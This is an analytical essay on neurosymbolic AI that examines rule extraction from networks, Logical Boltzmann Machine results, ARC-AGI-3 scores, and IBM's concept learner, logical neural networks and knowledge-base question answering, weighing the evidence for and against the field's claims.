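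People still have to supply the rule, so the penalty method does not ease the knowledge-acquisition bottleneck. Evans and Grefenstette point out in *Learning Explanatory Rules from Noisy Data* (2017) that logic tensor networks complete missing knowledge but do not induce new rules.

### Getting rules back out

Knowledge extraction, the derivation of symbolic rules that describe what a trained network does, could relieve that bottleneck. In one method, a program feeds the network many inputs, records the outputs, and fits a decision tree to these input-output pairs. Each path from the tree's root to a leaf is a rule that people can read.

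D'Avila Garcez and Lamb insist on judging such rules by fidelity, meaning how closely they reproduce the network's behaviour. This differs from accuracy. Suppose a network diagnoses 90 of 100 patients correctly. Rules that copy all 100 of its answers, including the ten mistakes, have a fidelity of 100% and an accuracy of 90%. Rules that diagnose everyone correctly have an accuracy of 100% but a fidelity of only 90%. A hospital might prefer the second set for treating patients, but only the first would help it find out why the network makes mistakes. They complain in their survey that many popular explanation tools no longer measure fidelity, and that LIME, one of the best known, can score very low on it.

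With translation in both directions, developers can train a network, extract rules from it, reason about them, put the corrected rules back, and train again. If an extracted rule is A → B, a doctor can ask for the smallest change to A that would bring the probability of B below a half. D'Avila Garcez expects that repeating this cycle will yield smaller networks that need less data, because rules learned in one task can help in another.

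He also argues that extracted rules stop errors from building up over a long chain of reasoning. This is true of errors in the network's arithmetic, since applying A → B and then B → C involves no rounding, but errors in the rules themselves still build up. If each of ten rules holds 95% of the time and their failures are independent, all ten hold about 60% of the time. MYCIN's developers also had to deal with uncertainty in rules, and extracting the rules from a network doesn't remove it.

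### Propositional fixation

John McCarthy, who coined the term "artificial intelligence", complained in 1988 that neural networks had a "propositional fixation". Propositional logic handles complete statements, such as "this patient has a fever". First-order logic adds variables and the quantifiers "for all" and "there exists", so a single sentence can cover every patient.

The meningitis neuron is an example of what he meant, since each of its inputs stands for one statement about one patient. If every statement of the form "X is a friend of Y" has its own neuron, a group of 1,000 people needs a million neurons, and one newcomer adds another 2,001. Logic tensor networks avoid this growth by using descriptions of X and Y to compute whether X is a friend of Y, but they still learn from a finite set of examples.

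D'Avila Garcez and Lamb see a natural division of labour here. To learn from examples alone that something holds for all x, a system would in theory have to see every x, so in practice it must draw the conclusion before it has seen them all. Once learned, the statement is easy to reason with, because one can substitute any x. A statement that something exists can be established by a single example, but it is awkward to reason with because it doesn't identify the thing that exists.

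D'Avila Garcez's example is the relation "greater than", learned in two settings. Pictures of block towers show which tower is taller, but the shape of a 7 doesn't show that it is greater than a 3, so a network has to learn that from labels. In both settings, X > Z whenever X > Y and Y > Z. A system that extracts this rule from the towers could reuse it for the digits. A network could be trained on all 120 descending triples of the ten digits, but the rule also covers the more than 166 million formed by the whole numbers from 1 to 1,000.

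D'Avila Garcez calls such reasoning provably correct, but the proof shows only that the conclusions follow from the rule, not that the rule is true. Suppose a network learns from a few football results in which the stronger team always won. Someone might extract the rule that if X beats Y and Y beats Z, then X beats Z. Reasoning exactly from this mistaken rule would then produce wrong predictions across the whole league. He accepts that rules need revision as data arrive, and that nothing guarantees the cycle will get closer to the truth.

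It is also unclear how far McCarthy's complaint applies to modern networks. D'Avila Garcez and Odense cite a 2023 result by William Merrill and Ashish Sabharwal that connects transformers, the networks behind language models, to a version of first-order logic with a majority quantifier. The variables in that logic range over positions in a finite input, so a transformer can evaluate some "for all" statements about its input text, which is less than McCarthy wanted.

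### Seven small data sets

The evidence that rules improve learning comes mostly from small experiments. Tran and colleagues tested a restricted Boltzmann machine, a network with one visible and one hidden layer that assigns an energy to every combination of values. They set its initial weights so that combinations that satisfied the rules had the lowest energy, then trained it on data.

They compared this Logical Boltzmann Machine with an ordinary one that started from random weights, with the symbolic learner Aleph, and with CILP++, a successor to CILP. The tasks included predicting which molecules cause mutations, judging chess endgames, and predicting four properties of possible Alzheimer's drugs. They built each initial network from the supplied rules and 2.5% or 10% of the data, then added 50 random hidden units. The ordinary network had 100 hidden units. The figures are percentages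 of correct answers on held-out data.

| Data set | Aleph | CILP++ | Ordinary network | Network with rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mutagenesis | 80.9 | 91.7 | 95.6 | **96.3** |
| Chess endgame | 99.6 | 98.4 | 99.7 | **99.8** |
| University records | 84.9 | 70.0 | 89.1 | **89.4** |
| Alzheimer's: amine | 78.7 | 79.0 | **79.1** | 78.3 |
| Alzheimer's: acetyl | **69.5** | 65.5 | 62.9 | 66.8 |
| Alzheimer's: memory | 68.6 | 60.4 | 68.5 | **71.8** |
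| Alzheimer's: toxic | 80.5 | 81.7 | 82.7 | **85.0** |

The network with rules came first on five of the seven data sets, but on three of those five it beat the ordinary network by less than a point, with overlapping margins of error. Across all seven, the rules added an average of 1.4 points, almost all of it from three of the Alzheimer's tasks. Tran and colleagues note that the two networks perform similarly when the ordinary network can already learn from the examples what the rules would add. If so, more data should make the rules less useful, which is roughly what Sutton would predict.

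The result is also older than it looks, because *Logical Boltzmann Machines* had already reported the five wins in 2021. The networks were tiny, with on the order of 100 hidden units, whereas GPT-3, a language model from 2020, had 175 billion parameters.

When used for reasoning, the system could solve logical formulas with up to about 100 variables. The best symbolic solvers for a related problem, satisfying as many clauses of a formula as possible, handle millions of variables. On six instances of that problem with 1,260 clauses each, the symbolic solver Loandra satisfied 1,089 clauses on average and the network 1,079. The gap is small, but the result gives little reason to move this kind of reasoning inside a network.

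### Has scaling failed?

In May 2025 Tran and colleagues wrote that the claim "scale is all you need" had not been confirmed. By December, d'Avila Garcez had gone further, concluding that the approach "has failed". He judges general intelligence by whether a system can cope with something new after seeing only a few examples.

ARC-AGI-3 tests something close to that. It puts the player in unfamiliar, game-like environments without instructions, so the player has to discover the rules and the goal by acting. *ARC-AGI-3* reports that when the ARC Prize Foundation launched the benchmark in March 2026, humans could solve every environment and frontier models scored under 1%. In November 2026, Zvi Mowshowitz reported in *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 had scored 79% on the standard setup. In *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, published the same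 month, he quotes ARC Prize figures showing that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3% on the same setup and 100% on one adapted for OpenAI's models.

The same model scored almost 30 points higher with the adapted setup. The significance of that gain for this debate depends on what the adaptation added. The network deserves the credit for the score if the adaptation only helped the model keep track of earlier moves, but a symbolic component deserves some of it if the adaptation searched for plans. This question doesn't arise for the scores on the standard setup, which are high enough to make d'Avila Garcez's verdict look wrong by his own measure. Tran and colleagues had themselves used an earlier ARC test as evidence against OpenAI's o1 model.

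D'Avila Garcez could fairly reply that these models owe their gains to more than size, since developers also use reinforcement learning and let models reason for longer before answering. But he counts extra computation at answering time as a step towards neurosymbolic AI, along with distillation, which trains a small network to imitate a large one. If methods this common support his view, it is hard to see what success by the large laboratories would be evidence against it. His complaint about data and energy is stronger, because a model that adapts to a new game after a few moves has still trained on an enormous amount of text.

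His alternative is to scale the cycle instead of the network, repeating it across many tasks. That depends on extraction, which he calls the main bottleneck. He admits that extracting knowledge from large language models is "a daunting task, if not impossible", and proposes extracting rules from small parts of a network while it is still training. But d'Avila Garcez and Lamb had reported in 2020 that losses in accuracy could compound when rules were extracted layer by layer from a deep network.

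## IBM's neuro-symbolic program and its results

IBM had more money to test these ideas than most university groups. In 2017 it started the MIT-IBM Watson AI Lab with MIT. IBM committed $240 million over ten years, according to IBM Research's profile of David D. Cox, who directs the lab for IBM. Neurosymbolic AI was one of the lab's early subjects.

### Waiting for neural networks

Researchers in the 1980s expected that neural networks would one day recognise images and process language, but it took decades to gather enough data and computing power. The MIT-IBM Watson AI Lab's *Neuro-Symbolic AI*, which the Brain Networks Laboratory was quoting by June 2019, argues that symbolic AI was similarly delayed because it needed capable neural networks, which were only then arriving. Cox makes the same point in TechTarget's *Neuro-symbolic AI emerges as powerful new approach*: "symbolic AI is still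 waiting, not for data or compute, but deep learning".

Cox meant that photographs and speech don't come as symbols, so somebody had to type the symbols in, as the nurse typed "stiff neck". He wants neural networks to produce the symbols, which the older methods can then reason about.

This argument fits symbolic AI's failures in robotics and image recognition, but not XCON's. XCON's orders were already lists of parts, so better perception would not have helped. The argument also assumes that neural networks would get good at perception without getting good at reasoning. If they learned to reason as well, symbolic AI would have much less left to do.

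IBM also had a commercial interest in neurosymbolic AI. SiliconANGLE's *Could neuro-symbolic AI become a household phrase in 2020?* (2020) describes IBM's plan to develop AI for businesses, which often need to explain their decisions. Sriram Raghavan, a vice president of IBM Research AI, told SiliconANGLE that neither neural nor symbolic AI alone could produce trustworthy, explainable systems, and he called neurosymbolic AI "the linchpin". IBM's experiments are better evidence for the thesis than its interviews, though its commercial interest doesn't make the thesis false.

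### Large things and metal spheres

The lab's best-known demonstration uses pictures of cubes, spheres and cylinders. In slides for a 2020 lecture, Cox shows one of these pictures and asks, "Are there an equal number of large things and metal spheres?" There are three of each, so the answer is yes.

*The Neuro-Symbolic Concept Learner* (Mao, Gan and colleagues, 2019) describes a system that answers such questions in three steps. Kautz uses the system as his example of a network that passes symbols to a reasoner.

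1. One neural network finds the objects, and another turns each object into a vector. To judge size, the system converts this vector into one that represents size alone and compares it with a learned vector for "large". The closer the two are, the more probable it is that the object is large.
2. A third network translates the question into a program, roughly equal(count(filter(large)), count(filter(metal, filter(sphere)))).
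3. Hand-written code runs the program on the objects.

Suppose a picture contains a large metal sphere, a small metal sphere and a large rubber cube. With invented numbers, the filter for large things might return 0.98, 0.05 and 0.97, which add up to 2.00. The filter for metal spheres might return 0.96, 0.94 and 0.02, which add up to 1.92. The counts nearly agree, so the system answers yes.

During training, the system receives only pictures, questions and correct answers. If it starts by giving the small sphere a probability of 0.40 instead of 0.94, the second count falls to 1.38 and the system underestimates the probability of "yes". Because the code does smooth arithmetic on probabilities, gradient descent can pass the error back through it and raise the 0.40. A program, like the route of Kautz's mouse, doesn't change gradually, so the translator uses reinforcement learning instead, with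 a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one.

Mao and colleagues began training with scenes of up to three objects and simple questions, such as what colour the cylinder is. The question about spheres would be a poor place to start, because two wrong counts can still be equal and so give the right answer by accident. They added questions about relations next and complex questions last, and found this order essential.

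They tested the system on CLEVR, a collection of computer-generated scenes with 70,000 training images. The table gives the percentage of correct answers for their system and two neural baselines, TbD and MAC, which learn where in the picture to look.

| System | All training images | 10% of training images |
|---|---|---|
| Neuro-Symbolic Concept Learner | 99.2 | 98.9 |
| TbD | 99.1 | 54.2 |
| MAC | 98.9 | 67.3 |

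With all the images, the three systems score almost the same. With a tenth of them, the concept learner loses 0.3 points, MAC loses 31.6 and TbD loses 44.9. Mao and colleagues also gave versions of both baselines a separate set of features for each object, but these still scored just over 50% on the smaller set. Object detection alone therefore doesn't explain why the concept learner needs fewer images. A more likely reason is that people programmed its counting and comparison operations, so it doesn't have to learn them.

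The journalist Luke Dormehl claimed much more in Digital Trends' *Neuro-symbolic A.I. is the future of artificial intelligence. Here's how it works*. He wrote that the question about spheres was "next to impossible" for the best neural networks, and attributed the opinion to Cox. The published scores contradict this. On CLEVR questions that compare two numbers, TbD and MAC both scored 99.4%, the concept learner scored 99.0%, and people scored 86.4%.

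The concept learner adapted better than TbD to unfamiliar scenes. After training on scenes with fewer than six objects and on fairly simple questions, it scored 98.8% on scenes and questions of every size, against 91.9% for TbD. It also learned a new colour, purple, from 100 images. It scored 93.9% on scenes with purple objects, 6.1 points more than TbD.

However, CLEVR suits this design unusually well because its creators generated the questions from programs, so hand-written operations can cover everything a question might require. The system learned what red looks like, but people had already specified that colour is a property. Its object detector had also trained on 4,000 images with a box marked around every object. On real photographs with human-written questions, the concept learner only matched neural baselines. Mao and colleagues showed large savings in data only where people could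 list every necessary operation in advance.

### Truth between two bounds

In *Logical Neural Networks* (2020), Riegel, Gray and colleagues combined the two traditions in a single network. Each neuron represents either a statement in a logical formula, such as "the patient has a high fever", or a connective, such as AND. Logic tensor networks, by contrast, keep their rules in the measure of error. Training can change the weights of a logical neural network, but constraints keep an AND neuron behaving like AND whenever its inputs are plainly true or false. This prevents rules from disappearing during training, a problem that d'Avila Garcez and Odense admit.

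Each neuron holds a lower and an upper bound on how true its statement is. Bounds of 1 and 1 mean true, 0 and 0 mean false, and 0 and 1 mean that nothing is known. A missing fact stays unknown, whereas many logic programs treat it as false.

The network can use several kinds of logic. In Łukasiewicz logic, named after a Polish logician, the truth value of "A implies B" is

min(1, 1 − A + B).

The rule is completely true if B is at least as true as A. Otherwise it loses as much truth as B falls short. Let A be "the patient has a high fever" and B "the patient needs a blood test". If A is at least 0.8 true and the rule is at least 0.9 true, then

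1 − A + B ≥ 0.9, so B ≥ A − 0.1 ≥ 0.7.

The network can also reason backwards. If B is at most 0.3 true and the rule is still at least 0.9 true, then A is at most 0.3 + 0.1 = 0.4 true. An expert system that only runs its rules forwards would not find this limit on A. The logical neural network passes bounds up and down its formulas until they stop changing.

Now suppose A is at least 0.8 true, but a doctor enters that B is at most 0.5 true. B's lower bound of 0.7 is above its upper bound, and training adds the difference of 0.2 to the error. Training can remove this contradiction by lowering the rule's bound from 0.9 to 0.7, since B then only has to be at least 0.5 true. The network can therefore start with imperfect rules and learn which ones to rely on less.

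It also avoids MYCIN's double counting. When several rules support a conclusion, the network normally keeps the highest lower bound. If five rules fire on copies of the same note and each gives a lower bound of 0.7, the combined lower bound is still 0.7. The drawback is that five independent pieces of evidence, each giving 0.7, also produce only 0.7.

Riegel and colleagues describe a variant in which the numbers are bounds on probabilities. The 0.7 in the blood-test example is then correct however A and B depend on each other. But the bounds become loose over a long chain of inferences. If each rule has a lower bound of 0.95, every step subtracts 0.05, so ten steps from a certain fact leave a lower bound of 0.5, and twenty leave 0, which gives no information. This treatment of uncertainty is sound, but a Bayesian network gives more precise answers when somebody can supply its probabilities.

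The tests of the logic itself were small. Riegel and colleagues started with 937 common-sense problems from a theorem-prover library of more than 22,000. They left out those that used functions or equality, which their network couldn't handle, and the network proved all 25 that remained. It also found every correct answer to 14 queries about an artificial university, but so did Stardog, an ordinary symbolic program.

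### Answering questions from a database

A more practical test was a system that answers English questions from DBpedia, a database of facts taken from Wikipedia. *Leveraging Abstract Meaning Representation for Knowledge Base Question Answering* (Kapanipathi, Abdelaziz and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of asking which actors starred in Spanish movies produced by Benicio del Toro. A neural parser turns the question into a graph of its meaning. Other components match "Benicio del Toro" and "starred" to DBpedia's names for them. The result is a logical query for every X who starred in some film Y whose country is Spain and whose producer is del Toro.

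The logical neural network then rejects queries that put the wrong kind of thing in a slot, and can fill in missing steps. DBpedia usually gives a city as a person's birthplace, so to decide whether Natalie Portman was born in the United States, the system needs a rule that anyone born in a city was born in that city's country. The researchers wrote this rule by hand.

They scored the system by F1, which combines the share of its answers that are right with the share of right answers it finds. On a scale of 0 to 100, it scored 31.3 on QALD-9, a test of 150 questions, beating the previous best of 29.8 by gAnswer. It scored 44.5 on LC-QuAD 1.0, a larger set in which most questions involve several relations, up from the previous best of 33.0 by QAmp.

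The logical network accounted for only part of the system's performance. On 200 LC-QuAD questions set aside for development, the full system scored 40.5. When the researchers replaced the logical network with a direct translation into SPARQL, the database's query language, the system still scored 37.6.

The lead on LC-QuAD lasted only months. By November 2021 a neural translation system had reached 49.1, according to *Reducing the impact of out of vocabulary words* (2021). In *Triad* (2024), Zong, Yan and colleagues tried GPT-4 on both tests in two ways. In one, GPT-4 answered from memory, and a search program matched its answers to DBpedia entries. In the other, which they call Triad, GPT-4 picked out the relevant entries and wrote a SPARQL query to run on the database.

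| System | QALD-9 | LC-QuAD 1.0 |
|---|---|---|
| IBM's system, with a logical neural network | 31.3 | 44.5 |
| GPT-4 from memory | 24.9 | 34.0 |
| GPT-4 querying the database | 41.6 | 56.4 |

GPT-4 did worse than IBM's system when it answered from memory, but better when it used the database through Triad. These results support Cox's idea that neural networks can produce symbols for exact methods to use. They are poor evidence for logical neural networks, because Triad doesn't have one.

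The two tests probably exaggerate how much a language model needs the database, because the correct answers are DBpedia's own entries. In *GRASP*, Walter and Bast (2025) give the example of a question about who was governor of Ohio at the end of 2011. Wikidata, a similar database, files "governor of Ohio" under Q17989863. Walter and Bast say a language model without help will almost certainly get this identifier wrong. The same model may well correctly name John Kasich as the governor, though.

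Two other experiments suggest that differences in naming account for much of the low score. When Tan, Min and colleagues accepted aliases and close matches in *Can ChatGPT Replace Traditional KBQA Models?* (2023), GPT-4 scored 57.2 from memory on a multilingual version of QALD-9, though that figure isn't directly comparable with IBM's. In *Lexicalization Is All You Need* (2024), GPT-4's score on QALD-9 rose from 28 to 40 when researchers gave it a hand-made dictionary linking English words to DBpedia's terms.

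Newer systems keep the database but rely more on the language model. Walter and Bast let a model search the database, run trial queries and revise them, without training it on that database. SPARQL-LLM gives the model a short description of the database and has it write the query. *SPARQL-LLM in the TEXT2SPARQL 2026 Challenge* (2026) reports that the system scored about 72 on English questions about DBpedia in a 2026 competition, 17% more than the runner-up. IBM's tests used different questions. An earlier paper on the system, *SPARQL-LLM* (2025), says its developers can't fully separate the effect of the description from that of the model's prior knowledge.

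### From logic to language models

IBM (2022) called logical neural networks "the core" of its neurosymbolic research in a summary of a workshop it held that January. Alexander Gray, who co-wrote *Logical Neural Networks* and was then IBM's vice president of AI Foundations, presented the whole research program, which covered language, planning and scientific discovery. One of its goals was to learn several tasks with a tenth of the usual data. Lamb, Marcus and Kaelbling gave invited talks.

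OpenAI released ChatGPT ten months later. Cox had told TechTarget that transformers were "not sufficient" for understanding language. He is now IBM's vice president for AI models, responsible for developing its large language models. In 2026 IBM and MIT added quantum computing to their joint research and renamed the lab the MIT-IBM Computing Research Lab, which Cox still leads with MIT's Aude Oliva.

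In IBM Research's *IBM charts a new research path with MIT*, an interview about the change, Cox recalls that the lab's early work covered many technologies, including generative AI. "Now it's clear which bets paid off," he says. He doesn't mention neurosymbolic AI. He still doubts that companies should compete to build the largest models because, he says, a model a tenth of the size catches up within a year. This reasoning supports smaller neural networks and doesn't involve logic-based methods.

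He wants to recover some of what programmers lost when they began writing instructions in English, including formal guarantees. IBM's Mellea project lets ordinary code call a language model for particular steps and check the output. Like Claude Code's conditionals, Mellea is neurosymbolic only under a broad definition.

Some of the older research continues. In April 2025 IBM Research's *Neuro-symbolic AI* still described the approach as "a pathway to achieve artificial general intelligence". It listed papers from 2024 and 2025 on logical credal networks, which bound the probabilities of logical statements, and on networks that explain their own outputs. *Building Intelligent Agents with Neuro-Symbolic Concepts* (2025) applies the ideas of the concept learner to agents. But the first two items on the MIT-IBM Watson AI Lab's list of neurosymbolic work are now about language models.

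IBM's change of direction is some evidence against the thesis. Cox and his colleagues knew these methods well, had ten years of funding and had publicly predicted success. They would have had less reason to change direction if logical neural networks had clearly been the better way to answer customers' questions.

The evidence is weak, though, because a company has to consider what will sell soon. Language models had created an enormous market, and IBM might have followed it even if its researchers still believed that symbolic methods would win in twenty years. If having products to sell is a reason to discount IBM's enthusiasm in 2020, it is also a reason to discount its later move. One company also doesn't represent the whole field. The University of Maryland's *This AI combo could unlock human-level intelligence*, a copy of Jones's feature, reports that interest in neurosymbolic AI jumped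 in about 2021 and shows no sign of slowing.

Developments since 2019 weaken the analogy IBM began with. If symbolic AI had mainly been held back by a lack of capable neural networks, it should have advanced quickly once they arrived. Neural networks are now far more capable than anything the lab had in 2019, so that lack can no longer explain why logical neural networks remain a specialist subject.
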